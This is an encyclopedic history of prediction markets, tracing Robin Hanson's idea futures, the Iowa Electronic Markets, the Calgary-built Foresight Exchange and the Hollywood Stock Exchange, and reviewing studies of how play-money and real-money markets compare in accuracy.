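# The Foresight Exchange in the history of prediction markets and forecasting

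## Hanson's proposal and the Iowa market, 1988–1994

The Foresight Exchange is an online prediction market, where people buy and sell bets on whether particular events will happen and the current price serves as a forecast. Players bet play money, which the site issues and nobody can buy or cash out. A discussion group in Calgary put the site online in 1994 as Idea Futures, taking the name and basic design from Robin Hanson. Hanson, who later became an economist, was working in artificial intelligence research when he came up with the idea. He dates it to the autumn of 1988 on his web page *Idea Futures*.

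That same year, professors at the University of Iowa opened a small real-money market on the presidential election. The two projects had different aims, and neither seems to have drawn on the other at the start, though Hanson soon cited the Iowa work.

### Paying people to be right

In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1990), a paper for a London conference on gambling and risk, Hanson argued that academia rewards people for telling a good story rather than for being right. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. Being proved right twenty years later is little help to someone who was denied tenure for an unpopular idea. Reviewers risk nothing when they turn down good work. Hanson compared this system to an industry in which anonymous makers of rival products decide which new products can go on sale. He later made the same charge against media pundits.

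Hanson's remedy was to let people bet, which he noted was an old idea. Around 1651, chemical physicians, whom the established doctors kept out of the British schools, offered to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half, and wager 300 florins on which group would have fewer funerals. Hanson wanted standing markets on most scientific disputes, with newspapers and governments treating the odds as the current expert consensus. He called these markets "idea futures", by analogy with corn futures.

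Hanson's historical example is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Wegener could have offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, implying that the theory had at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who called it impossible would then have had to bet against him or let the 20% stand, because ridicule would not have changed it.

The proposal was also a way to pay for research. A foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino normally has to choose a team and a method. Hanson suggested that it subsidise a betting market on the answer instead. He later called this subsidy an "information prize" because the money goes to whoever first brings information to the question, whereas an ordinary prize goes to whoever first accomplishes some task. In the abstract of a 1993 paper, included in *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson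 preferred information prizes because ordinary ones either suit only specific feats whose value is foreseeable or leave judges so much discretion that bias can go unnoticed.

The 1990 paper gives a fictional example in which the market puts the chance that the neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value at 4%. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and learns that the chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against the high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%, then publishes, persuades other physicists, and begins selling at 0.7%. It clears $400,000. But a bet against the high mass gains only about two and a half cents on the dollar over that price range, so the laboratory would have to commit roughly $15 million to earn that much. Such information prizes need very deep markets, or questions whose odds start nearer 50%.

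### How a coupon yields a probability

Trading starts from a claim, a precisely worded statement that a judge will later rule true or false. For each claim, a bank sells pairs of coupons. The YES coupon pays $1 if the claim is ruled true and the NO coupon pays $1 if it is ruled false, so a pair is always worth $1 and the bank can sell it at that price without risk. A buyer who wants only one side keeps that coupon and sells the other. Hanson's standard example, given in his 1992 article *Idea Futures* in the transhumanist journal *Extropy*, is a coupon worth $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. If it trades at 23 cents, the market odds of a landing are 23%.

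Suppose a YES coupon costs 0.21 and a trader thinks the claim is 40% likely to be true. The trader should buy, because by that estimate the coupon is worth 0.40 on average, and the expected gain is 0.40 − 0.21 = 0.19 per coupon.

How the purchase affects the price depends on how the market matches traders. Many markets use an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, in which a trade happens only when two offers meet. The buyer takes the cheapest coupons first, say a hundred at 0.21, then pays the next seller 0.25 and perhaps the one after that 0.32. The expected gain shrinks as the price rises and disappears at 0.40. Someone who thinks the claim is only 10% likely has reason to buy NO coupons at 0.79, since they seem worth 0.90. The price settles when neither side expects enough profit to keep trading.

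An order book works badly in a thin market, where there are so few traders that prices seldom move and buying and selling prices are far apart. To address this, Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price so that traders need not wait for a partner. The program's possible loss depends on how much cash its sponsor puts in, and that loss is the subsidy in an information prize.

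Reading the price as a probability takes some further assumptions. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz, two Iowa professors, set them out for their own market in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). In the standard model a price is an expected payoff weighted by how much an extra dollar matters to traders in each outcome. For a YES coupon this comes to

price = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

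where p is the probability that traders assign to the claim, m₁ is the value to them of an extra dollar if it proves true, and m₀ the value if it proves false. When the two values are equal the price is simply p. That holds if traders are indifferent to risk, or if the event hardly touches their wealth, which is a fair description of someone with $50 on an election. If a dollar is worth half as much when the claim is true, a 40% chance trades at 0.25.

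Hanson saw this difficulty but thought it minor for most questions. He made an exception for a claim that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, because few people would buy it even if they believed it. Nuclear war raises a similar problem, since there may be no bank left to pay the winner.

The model also assumes that traders share the same expectations, which is awkward because the market depends on disagreement. Berg and Rietz acknowledge this, noting that heavy trading is hard to reconcile with a 1982 theorem under which fully rational traders would have no reason to trade. They base their case on the accuracy of past prices.

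### Objections and replies

More than thirty objections make up most of the 1990 paper. The most immediate was that the scheme was illegal. Britain was the only country Hanson knew of that allowed bets on science, and its bookmakers took them mainly for publicity, on subjects like UFOs and Yetis. He replied that anti-gambling laws had once covered life insurance and commodity futures too, until their advocates won exemptions, and that science bets are too slow to feed compulsive gambling. As a fallback, he proposed a game played for "bragging rights" instead of money, though he conceded that this made the incentives suspect. Evidence on whether it does came only later.

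In reply to the concern that too few people would trade, Hanson pointed to market makers and money from research funders. He also argued that even $100 staked on a question produces visible odds and some reason to be honest, and that two friends making a bet are a very thin market, yet people make such bets all the time. But he granted that traders prefer busy markets, so expecting a market to be thin can make it thin. A sponsor can keep a price on offer, but attracting informed people to correct that price is harder, and Hanson's reply addresses this problem less well.

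Hanson proposed letting traders choose among coupons on the same claim with different judges, so they could favour organisations with a record of fairness. Judges could split a verdict, awarding, say, 98% to one side. The judges' fee would come out of the coupons' value, which would give everyone a reason to sell before the judging date, once the answer had become obvious.

For small markets that could not afford a judge, Hanson proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose a market holds $10 and can spend at most 10% of it on judging, but the judge charges $5. The bank gambles the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of getting $50. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and no judge is needed. If it wins, 10% of the $50 pays the fee. Traders lose nothing on average from the gamble itself, though they take on more risk. The scheme is ingenious, but it is hard to picture many ordinary bettors accepting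 it.

Hanson also addressed the concern that a rich company could manipulate a market by buying the odds it wanted. He replied that influencing a market costs money each time, and that a false price lets better-informed traders profit. He illustrated this in the *Extropy* article with an invented story about Pat, a graduate student who opens a market on a physical effect that the local expert has dismissed. The university, embarrassed, spends overhead funds to push the odds from 15% down to 2%. The $100,000 now at stake attracts speculators, who hire students to redo the calculations, and after some years Pat turns out to be right. The story proves nothing, but it shows how a manipulator's money could fund the research that undoes the manipulation. This works only if outsiders notice the false price and have capital to spare, so in a market with six active traders such a price could last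 a long time.

Hanson was less confident about questions that take a long time to settle. If a claim takes decades to settle, a trader who is right may earn so little per year that it makes sense to put the money elsewhere, and the price stays wrong. Hanson proposed holding the stakes in shares or bonds, so that they earn a return in the meantime, and linking distant questions to nearer ones. Even with these measures, he expected long-term prices to be less reliable.

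### Wall charts, a board game and an email game

Hanson tried the idea on colleagues almost at once. He was consulting for Xanadu, a Californian company building a hypertext publishing system, when two chemists announced in the spring of 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. He recalls in *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he put up a paper market maker on the common room wall. Employees and consultants bet on whether a small device would generate over a watt of net fusion power by the start of 1991. Eighteen people took part, with their stakes publicly posted. The price fell to 7% by May 1990.

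A second market then replaced it, on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. The manager, Marc Stiegler, proposed it to focus employees on the risk of delay. The price began around 70%. The market ran until Xanadu lost the backing of its parent company, Autodesk, in 1992, and Deng died before the product was delivered. One miss does not show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but a former employee's comment under the post points to a weakness in the market. The active traders, according to the comment, were all software developers who knew little about events at Autodesk, where the decisive news came from, so the price could reflect little of that information.

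Hanson also designed a board game in which players bet on a murder mystery as it unfolds, but he failed to sell it. For the *Extropy* article he simplified the mechanism into a home version that used poker chips and a pencil to mark the current price. He never finished his email game, which was meant to let academics around the world play for reputation. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a history of the project in the archive of an Austrian digital-arts prize, he spent too long on elaborate internal features and neglected the interface. By about 1992 he had burned out on the subject, and in 1993 he went back to graduate school at Caltech. The *Extropy* article ends with an appeal to readers to build the system themselves, since he doubted he could do it alone.

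### The Iowa Electronic Markets

The Iowa professors had a narrower question, which was whether a market could forecast an election better than an opinion poll. They also wanted students to learn trading with real money. Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* quotes Robert Forsythe, one of the founders, on the first market in 1988. That market had fewer than 200 traders and less than $5,000, and only members of the university could join because the founders had no regulatory approval.

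In 1992 the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American agency that oversees futures markets, sent Iowa a no-action letter. Such a letter is a promise not to recommend enforcement, but it does not declare a market legal. The CFTC (1992) based the promise on Iowa's statements that the purpose was academic, the four professors in charge took no pay, there would be fewer than 1,000 traders, and nobody could invest more than $500. Typical stakes were $25 or less.

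A broader letter replaced it in June 1993. According to the agency's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008), Iowa could list contracts on elections, economic indicators and certain exchange rates, with 1,000 to 2,000 traders in any one market, the same $500 limit and no profit for the operators. The CFTC (2026) still cited the 1993 letter in a notice this March. On his web page, Hanson lists the legal obstacles to idea futures and adds that respected academics can sometimes get exceptions.

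Iowa's market uses an order book and sells its contracts in $1 sets, much like Hanson's coupon pairs. It has two main kinds of election contract. A winner-take-all contract pays $1 or nothing, and its price can be read as a probability. A vote-share contract pays in proportion to the vote, so a contract on a candidate who gets 40% of the two-party vote pays 40 cents, and its price is a forecast of that share.

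In the best-known test, *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the prices of the vote-share contracts with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. They found that the market was closer to the final result 74% of the time and that it beat the polls significantly in every election more than 100 days before the vote.

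That record is good but somewhat flattering. Poll respondents say how they would vote today, while traders guess how the country will vote in November. The usual rationale for trusting markets, according to Erikson and Wlezien (2012), is that traders can allow for things that polls do not yet register. A raw poll taken in spring is therefore easy to beat, and a forecast built from polls would be harder. The 964 polls also cover only five outcomes, so they are far from being 964 independent tests. Nor does accuracy about vote shares establish that winner-take-all prices are good probabilities. Berg and Rietz found that in Iowa's contracts on computer companies' share returns, unlikely outcomes were priced too low and likely ones too high at most horizons longer than a day.

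The Iowa market did well even though its traders were not a representative sample of voters. In a voluntary survey of the 2004 traders, 90% of respondents were men and 89% had college degrees. Their expectations also split along party lines, with 68% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans expecting John Kerry to win the popular vote.

Attempts to manipulate the price have had little lasting effect. The University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013) mentions two researchers who tried to move the 2000 presidential market and failed. One evening in October 2004, two traders drove Kerry's vote-share price from 0.488 to 0.700 in six minutes with small trades. Within 75 minutes, somebody was offering to sell at 0.482. It is unclear whether this was manipulation or a mistake, but the price corrected as Hanson had predicted, at least for a presidential election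 that thousands of people were watching.

Few of the questions that interested Hanson draw that kind of crowd. Iowa's organisers chose a few contracts, nearly all on events with a fixed date and an official result, and they could use real money because they kept the stakes small and the purpose academic. Hanson wanted anyone to be able to open a market on anything, including claims that might take a generation to settle and need a panel of judges to interpret. No regulator had offered an exemption for such markets. After the Calgary group came across the *Extropy* article in 1994, they adopted Hanson's open list of questions but did not use real money.

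## The Foresight Exchange and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, from 1994

The Calgary group, which called itself the BioSimulation group, or BS group, met once a week in the graduate students' bar at the University of Calgary to talk about artificial life, neural networks and nanotechnology. In 1994 David McFadzean, a former computer science student who subscribed to *Extropy*, brought in Hanson's article, thinking the group might try its idea as a game on paper. The members soon decided to put the game on the World Wide Web instead. They liked the idea of an honest consensus on scientific disputes, but they were at least as excited about the Web, which was still new.

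### Building the game

On 31 July 1994 Sean Morgan, a manufacturing engineer in the group, emailed Hanson that work on a server had started. On 9 August Hanson replied with a summary of his unfinished email game and its code. A first test version was running by 15 August, and on 23 September the group announced a second one to the Extropians, an email list linked to the journal. By 6 October players could add their own claims. From 25 November the program automatically posted the current odds to newsgroups, the internet's discussion boards. These dates come from a history that Hanson, Morgan and Mark James wrote in 1995 for the Ars Electronica prize.

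Morgan and James did the programming. Both worked at the Alberta Research Council, which hosted the game without making it an official project, and they had to learn the programming language Perl to build it. Morgan designed the system and the interface and wrote rough code that more or less worked. James made it fast, secure and reliable, and took over administration when Morgan changed jobs in January 1995. McFadzean ran the mailing lists where players discussed claims. Duane Hewitt, a geneticist, dealt with the press, and he and Ken Kittlitz did most of the work on a conference paper about the project. Hanson advised by email and had not met any of them in person when work began.

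The site had about 30 users after a month and more than 600 by 11 April 1995. That June it won the Golden Nica, the top award of the Prix Ars Electronica, in the World Wide Web category. The prize archive lists the site under Hanson's name, although Hanson credits Morgan with starting it. Hanson calls it the first general betting game on the Web and the first to let users introduce their own claims.

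Growth then slowed. Arar's newspaper report *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry* (1995) put the number of players at about 1,200 in late July. Risk's *Idea futures invade Net* (1995) gave 1,500 traders in November, within fourteen months of the exchange's opening. Eight years later, after a Pentagon plan for a similar market had put such sites in the news, the exchange had almost 2,000 members, according to a *New York Times* report that Investment Executive summarised in October 2003.

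Idea Futures became the Foresight Exchange between late 1995 and the summer of 1999. The new name probably helped to spread the mistaken belief that it was created by the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. The institute plays no part in the founders' history. In 2001, when the journal *Science* published a favourable analysis of the exchange's prices, the institute congratulated the exchange's team in a short post, *Idea futures in Science*, and then advertised a separate market of its own. Real connections could also have caused the confusion, since Hanson had published a proposal, "Market-Based Foresight", in the institute's newsletter in 1990, and the institute later ran its own market on the Calgary software. A former player's blog post, *Idea Futures meme spreads* (2003), credits the Extropians, which is more accurate, since McFadzean and Kittlitz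 both belonged to their email list.

### From a claim to a payment

In 1995, anyone could join by giving a real name, a valid email address and a phone number. Each player received $50 a week in play money. Posting a claim cost $50, a fee that Hewitt told Arar was "to keep people from swamping us with questions". By late July there were about 150 claims, on subjects including a cure for AIDS, time travel and the trial of O.J. Simpson.

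Members of the mailing lists worked on the wording of a draft claim before it opened. The finished claim had a short ticker symbol, a page of full text and a deadline for judgment. The details could change what a claim was worth. The claim titled "Human Clone before 2005" required the clone to live to the age of one, as the former player recalls in *Idea Futures meme spreads*, so a birth in the summer of 2004 would have been too late.

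Each claim also needed a judge. Under the rules that Midas Oracle described in 2007, the judge was one of the exchange's volunteers and had to be independent of the claim's owner. This was much simpler than Hanson's plan, which called for competing, paid judges.

Trading then went through an order book. The site displayed three prices for every claim: the highest bid, the lowest offer to sell and the last sale. In late July 1995 the claim WedP, that Roman Catholic priests would be allowed to marry by 2005, had a highest bid of 18 cents, a lowest offer of 23 cents and a last sale at 20 cents. A player who wanted YES coupons immediately paid 23 cents each. A player who wanted NO coupons could trade against the 18-cent bid and pay 82 cents each, because a YES and a NO coupon together were always worth $1. Anyone who disliked both prices could post an offer in between and wait. A player who thought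 the chance was 20% had no reason to accept either price, so the order book gave a range for the probability rather than a single figure.

The claim BC96, that Bill Clinton would be re-elected, had a bid of 36 cents and an offer of 42 cents. Coupons on Colin Powell running for president were offered at 21 cents, and coupons on nudity on network television by 1999 at 80 cents.

After the judge ruled, most claims paid all or nothing, but some paid on a sliding scale. A coupon on the film *Waterworld* paid 2 cents for every $1 million it took in its opening weekend, up to $1 for $50 million or more. The coupon traded in the mid-50s in cents, so players expected an opening of roughly $27 million or $28 million.

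Players competed on a score equal to their net worth divided by all the play money they had received. Someone who had received $1,000 and now held $1,100 in cash and coupons would score 1.1. Because of the division, nobody could climb the rankings just by collecting the allowance for longer. Hanson's own score in July 1995 was only slightly above 1.

The exchange refused claims about sport. Hewitt explained in 1995 that Las Vegas and others already provided plenty of sports betting. Kittlitz gave a more practical reason in an interview with Midas Oracle from about 2007. The founders had meant the site mainly for science and technology, and he did not want a couple of dozen claims a day about that night's games cluttering it. The site still carried claims outside science, such as the five on the Simpson trial. But the rule excluded the questions most likely to bring people back every evening,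 and the exchange must have lost some players as a result.

### Thin trading and slow questions

Kittlitz complained in the same interview that on a plain order book the gap between buying and selling prices can be enormous and the volume of trade tiny, and that this was often the case on the Foresight Exchange. At the 1995 prices, someone who bought a WedP coupon at 23 cents and changed their mind a minute later could get only 18 cents for it, a loss of more than a fifth, even though WedP was among the claims a newspaper had picked out as interesting.

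One cause was the small number of players per claim. With 1,200 players and 150 claims, there were eight players per claim, and many of them presumably seldom traded. Iowa was allowed about as many traders in a single market as the exchange had in total. The exchange's main novelty was letting anyone add a claim, but every new claim spread the same players more thinly. Hanson had proposed an automated market maker for this situation years earlier, yet the exchange opened without one. It was still on the wish list that Kittlitz (2005) published in *ideafutures Project Page* when he made the software available for download. By then at least one player had written a robot trader, Markybot, but a player's robot trades for its owner's profit and is not required to keep a price on offer.

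A different problem was that claims years from settling could trade below 100% even when they were certain to come true. O'Connor (2003), in *Foresight Exchange*, noticed two such claims, both heavily traded. One was that the date 1 January 2007 would exist, which traded at 95%, and the other was the same claim about 1 January 2015, which traded at 93%. He attributed these prices to players' limited funds. A coupon bought at 95 in July 2003 would earn about 5% in three and a half years, and one bought at 93 would earn less than 8% in more than eleven. A player who expected to do better elsewhere had no reason to tie up points in either.

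The same effect would distort claims that people cared about. If a claim that is certain to come true can trade at 93%, an impossible one can trade at 7%, because a player who bets against it must lock up 93 points for years to win 7. A low price on a distant scientific breakthrough might therefore mean that players gave it a small chance, or that nobody thought betting against it was worth the wait. Hanson had foreseen this weakness, and the exchange specialised in long-term questions.

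Players could sell to someone else before the judge ruled. In the comments under *Idea Futures meme spreads*, the original poster suspected that people who guessed where the consensus was heading might do as well at the game as people who guessed the future. That is a fair worry about any market in which the answer is ten years away. Hewitt also had the impression in 1995 that prices followed the news more than they anticipated it, although he credited the market with expecting the Dow Jones index to pass 4,200.

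A claim's deadline could matter as much as the event itself. In 2003 Gavin Peters, a programmer in Toronto, was betting on whether California's governor, Gray Davis, would lose a recall election. The claim required the state to certify the result by 16 November. When judges postponed the vote in mid-September, Peters hurried to switch sides, since even a defeat for Davis might now come too late to count. A week later another ruling restored the original date, and he was down to half his original play money, according to Investment Executive. Traders were responding sensibly to the legal calendar, so someone who read the price as a measure of Davis's popularity would have misunderstood it.

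### A failed business

The founders tried to turn the game into a company in 1995. Hewitt talked about finding corporate sponsors or charging players for a larger weekly allowance. The Alberta Research Council was interested in using the site to keep track of new technology, and one of the council's department heads called the site "a cheap way to get the opinions of 600 people". Risk, a magazine about financial risk, suggested a larger use, which was hedging against business losses. For example, a maker of video cassettes for the failing Betamax format could have protected itself by betting on its rival, VHS. But a hedge has to pay out real money when things go wrong, and the magazine concluded that without real money the market was little more than an interesting model.

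Using real money would have made the group subject to gambling laws. They considered running the exchange offshore, probably in the Caribbean, but decided against it. Kittlitz told Midas Oracle that the founders might then have been permanently shut out of North America, away from the people they knew, which he called "quite a disincentive". He also admitted that trying to start a business had quickly shown how little the group knew about business. Their company, Ideosphere, passed to Kumo Software, and Hanson thought it was defunct, though the exchange continued. In July 1995, players had put the chance of a real-money version of the game at about 81%.

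Kittlitz, then the exchange's administrator, reported in *Status of Idea Futures Project* (1999) that the software had also been through trials in industry and universities by August 1999. Volunteers kept the site going. The latest trades with a known date are from September 2003, when Peters was changing his bets. The last sign that the site was working is a version of the Midas Oracle timeline, revised after the end of 2008, that still describes the exchange in the present tense. It is unclear whether the exchange went on much longer.

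### Real money for the Foresight Institute's associates

The Foresight Institute's own market was very small but used real money. The institute set it up on the Calgary software for a 1999 meeting of its senior associates, a class of members. Technical faults then kept it out of use for some months. At the 2000 meeting, Hanson, Kittlitz and Chris Hibbert helped people trade, and the members put in another $1,300, according to the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). Only senior associates could take part, and they joined by sending a cheque.

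The institute invested the stakes in a fund that followed the S&P 500 share index and adjusted the accounts to its value, much as Hanson had suggested in 1990. This suited the claims, most of which had deadlines between 2010 and 2030. The odds were 52–55% that the first intelligence in a computer would be an "upload", copied from the structure of a particular person's brain. On the claim that an upload would happen before 2030, the best bid was 20 and the lowest offer 60, a gap too wide to give much of a forecast.

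The most active trading was over the date of the Feynman Grand Prize, the institute's award for a breakthrough in nanotechnology. After the 1999 meeting, the odds that somebody would win it by 2010 were 15–18%. At the 2000 meeting, a member who was sure of an early award bought every coupon on offer below 90. Others quickly pushed the prices back down, but only to 25–30% for 2010. Perhaps the buyer had persuaded some of them, but it is just as likely that the other members of such a small market lacked both the money and the inclination to push the price all the way back. Real stakes led people to bet on their opinions, as Hanson had hoped, but trading remained thin.

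### The Hollywood Stock Exchange

Max Keiser and Michael Burns founded the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX) on 12 April 1996. It was also a play-money game on the Web, but its players bought and sold shares in films, actors and directors, along with options on events such as the Oscars. The Calgary players had been betting on *Waterworld*'s opening weekend nine months before HSX opened, but there is no documented link between HSX's founding and either the Calgary group or Hanson. Hanson listed HSX among newer play-money markets on his web page and disclaimed any relation with those markets.

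HSX had a much larger following, and the Midas Oracle timeline ranked it as the most popular play-money exchange in 2008. Its subject was probably the main reason. *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points* (Saunders, 2001) introduced the two sites with the examples of Julia Roberts and the date of a cure for AIDS, and far more people have an opinion about Julia Roberts. New films also arrive every week, and their box-office figures are published soon after release. Players therefore found out quickly who had been right and could put their winnings into the next film, whereas someone who bought WedP coupons in 1995 might have had to wait ten years. Box-office figures also seldom need a judge to interpret them.

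Trading was also easier on HSX because a program called the Virtual Specialist automated it. The program was named after the stock-exchange dealers who keep a market going in particular shares. Newcomers did not have to wait for another player to take the other side of a trade, as they had to in Calgary's order book. Keiser and Burns received a patent in 1999 that covered trading virtual securities with virtual currency over a network, according to Surf Wiki's *Hollywood Stock Exchange*.

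HSX also sold its trading data as market research to entertainment, consumer-goods and financial companies, and as material for radio, television and newspapers. Its clients included Warner Bros. and MGM, according to The Escapist. The financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald bought the company in 2001. A studio can use an early estimate of a film's takings to decide how heavily to promote it, but it is harder to identify a buyer for a forecast of whether priests will marry, even a good one.

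Subject matter may not account for the whole difference, though. From June 2007 to May 2009, the magazine *Popular Science* ran a play-money exchange on HSX's trading software, and it ended with 33,339 registered users. The Foresight Exchange had gathered fewer than 2,000 members in nine years. The comparison is imperfect because the magazine could recruit from its readers and many more people were online by then than in 1994. Still, a science magazine's exchange attracted many users once it had a ready audience and software that let people trade at any time.

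## Play money against real money: the evidence, 2001–2026

On his web page, Hanson called the odds on the Foresight Exchange and similar play-money sites "often too optimistic". He thought they did fairly well for play money, but that a real-money market "would do much better". Most economists would have agreed, since people who bet their own money have a reason to find out the facts and to bet what they really believe.

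Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, argued that play money might give good forecasters more influence than real money does, even if it gives them less reason to do research. In any market, traders with more money can move the price further. On a real-money exchange, that money may come from a salary or an inheritance, which has little to do with forecasting. Players on a play-money exchange all start with the same small sum and get rich only by being right repeatedly. Emile Servan-Schreiber ran a play-money exchange called NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the answer.

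### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a market is well calibrated, about 20% of the claims priced at 0.20 come true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25.

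A market can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse Brier score. Suppose that two out of ten claims come true. A market that prices all ten at 0.20 is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones, and its Brier score is 0.16. Another market prices the two true claims at 0.80 and the eight false ones at 0.05. Its calibration is worse, because everything it priced at 0.80 came true, yet it scores 0.01 and is far more useful. Good calibration means that people can read a market's prices as probabilities, but not that its traders knew much.

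### The Foresight Exchange and Hollywood prices

*The Power of Play* (Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues, 2000), a technical report that *Science* published in brief in February 2001, is the main study of the Foresight Exchange's accuracy. It sorted 161 settled claims into six groups by their price 30 days before they expired. The prices matched the outcomes well. Roughly one in five of the claims priced around 0.2 came true, according to an NEC Research Institute press release, *The power of play* (2001). Saunders reported that claims at 80 cents came true about 80% of the time.

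This was encouraging, but 161 claims is a small sample, only about 27 per group if spread evenly. With 27 claims, a frequency near 0.50 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 27), or about 0.096, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points either way. For a group priced near 0.20, the margin is about 15 points. Prices could have been considerably too optimistic, as Hanson suspected, without the study detecting it.

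The 30-day horizon is a bigger limitation. Many claims said that something would happen by a certain date, and a month before the deadline it is often obvious that it won't. The exchange was meant for questions whose answers were years away. The NEC Research Institute quoted three such prices from early 2001: 77% for the discovery of the Higgs boson (a subatomic particle) by 2005, 14% for a cure for HIV by 2005, and 50% for a moon base by 2025. None of these happened in time, though physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012. The three prices have a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Three examples from a press release are hardly a fair sample, and any price looks too high once the event has failed to happen, but these prices don't suggest that the exchange's long-range forecasts were accurate.

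Evidence from Manifold, a newer play-money site, suggests that optimism may fade as the deadline approaches. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found YES prices too high by an average of around 8 points early in a market's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. If the Foresight Exchange had a similar bias, most of it would not have shown up in prices from the last month. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that Manifold's traders also overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, though it is not clear that using real money would correct this.

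Pennock and colleagues found HSX accurate too. Nominees priced at 10 Hollywood dollars on its Oscar, Emmy and Grammy markets won about twice as often as those priced at 5. Saunders reported that the highest-priced nominees won six of the eight main Oscars in 2001, and that film prices had a 94% correlation with box-office earnings. Hahn and Tetlock mention that Hollywood play-money markets beat four out of five columnists at predicting the Oscars.

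The correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some films earn many times more than others and forecasts can rank them correctly while missing the amounts. In *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008) measured the errors on 568 films released from 1999 to 2002, dividing the gap between the forecast and actual opening by the average of the two. The median error was between 27% and 36%, depending on the year. A forecast of $30 million for a film that opens at $22 million has an error of about 31%.

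Trading may not have been necessary for a web game to produce good forecasts. In *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games*, Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) studied a Formula One competition alongside the two exchanges and found that its players' collective predictions were also good forecasts of the races.

### Football, films and the Dow

In the autumn of 2003, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared play money with real money on the same questions, which none of the work above did. They used American football games, comparing prices on TradeSports, a real-money Irish betting exchange aimed at Americans, with prices on NewsFutures, which gave new players a little play money and more if they ran low. Both listed winner-take-all contracts on each game. For 14 weeks, the researchers recorded the last price on each exchange before noon on the day of each game, covering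 208 games in all.

The mean absolute error, here the average probability a market gave to the losing team, was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures. Both had a Brier score of about 0.22. The differences were far too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures was 11th and TradeSports 12th.

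A simple average of the contestants' own forecasts had an error of 0.443, so neither market was much more accurate than a poll. Football games are hard to predict, and most of what anyone knows about them is in the newspapers. The paper acknowledges that fans and bettors in the large markets were already doing the research, so a cash incentive could add little. It argues that the two exchanges were probably not just copying bookmakers, because their prices differed by an average of 3.4 points.

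E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz (2006) tried a wider range of questions. They too found no difference on team sports (baseball, basketball and hockey), according to Gruca and colleagues. But real-money markets were significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and on a small mixed group of other events that included politics, tennis and golf. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that traders on both kinds of exchange can look up bookmakers' odds on team games, but that when there are no odds to copy, people with better information take it to the exchange that pays for it. This explanation is plausible for politics, but less so for tennis and golf, because bookmakers quote odds on those too.

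If the explanation is right, real-money markets should also be more accurate on films. Gruca and colleagues compared HSX with real-money markets at Iowa on 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, and found an average error of 31% on HSX and 41% at Iowa. The difference favoured play money but fell just short of statistical significance. Iowa's contracts covered ranges of box-office takings, so the researchers had to convert the prices into a single figure. As a check, they also compared how often each market's prices indicated the correct range. Both markets' prices did so for seven films, Iowa's alone for three and HSX's alone for two.

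Iowa was a weak example of a real-money market, though. In nearly half of its markets, all the traders were business students who had received $5 or $10 to trade with and had to make at least two trades for their course. Only people with an academic affiliation could take part, so a well-informed studio employee could not have profited. Iowa's and HSX's errors also had a correlation of 0.93, and both forecasts for *The Matrix* were wrong by the same wide margin. Traders on both were probably relying on much the same information, and Iowa's traders could look up the HSX price for free.

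Sport and films may be poor subjects for testing whether real money makes markets more accurate. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting and film events, and found that the markets had only a small advantage. Where a market barely improves on a poll, the choice between play money and real money can't matter much.

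### Hypermind, Manifold and the large exchanges

The longest recent record for play money comes from Hypermind's report on its own exchange, which deals mostly in politics and economics. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), published in July 2026, covers the exchange's 1,141 settled markets since 2014. Polymarket and Kalshi are the two largest real-money exchanges.

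| Exchange | Currency | Brier score at midpoint | Adjusted to Hypermind's mix of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | play money, with prizes | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | real money | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | real money | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Polymarket's score comes from only 259 markets and Kalshi's from only 183, chosen because other forecasting sites had asked similar questions. Because the three exchanges listed different questions in different years, Servan-Schreiber concludes only that their scores are in the same range. He says a proper comparison would need prices taken at the same moment on identically worded questions.

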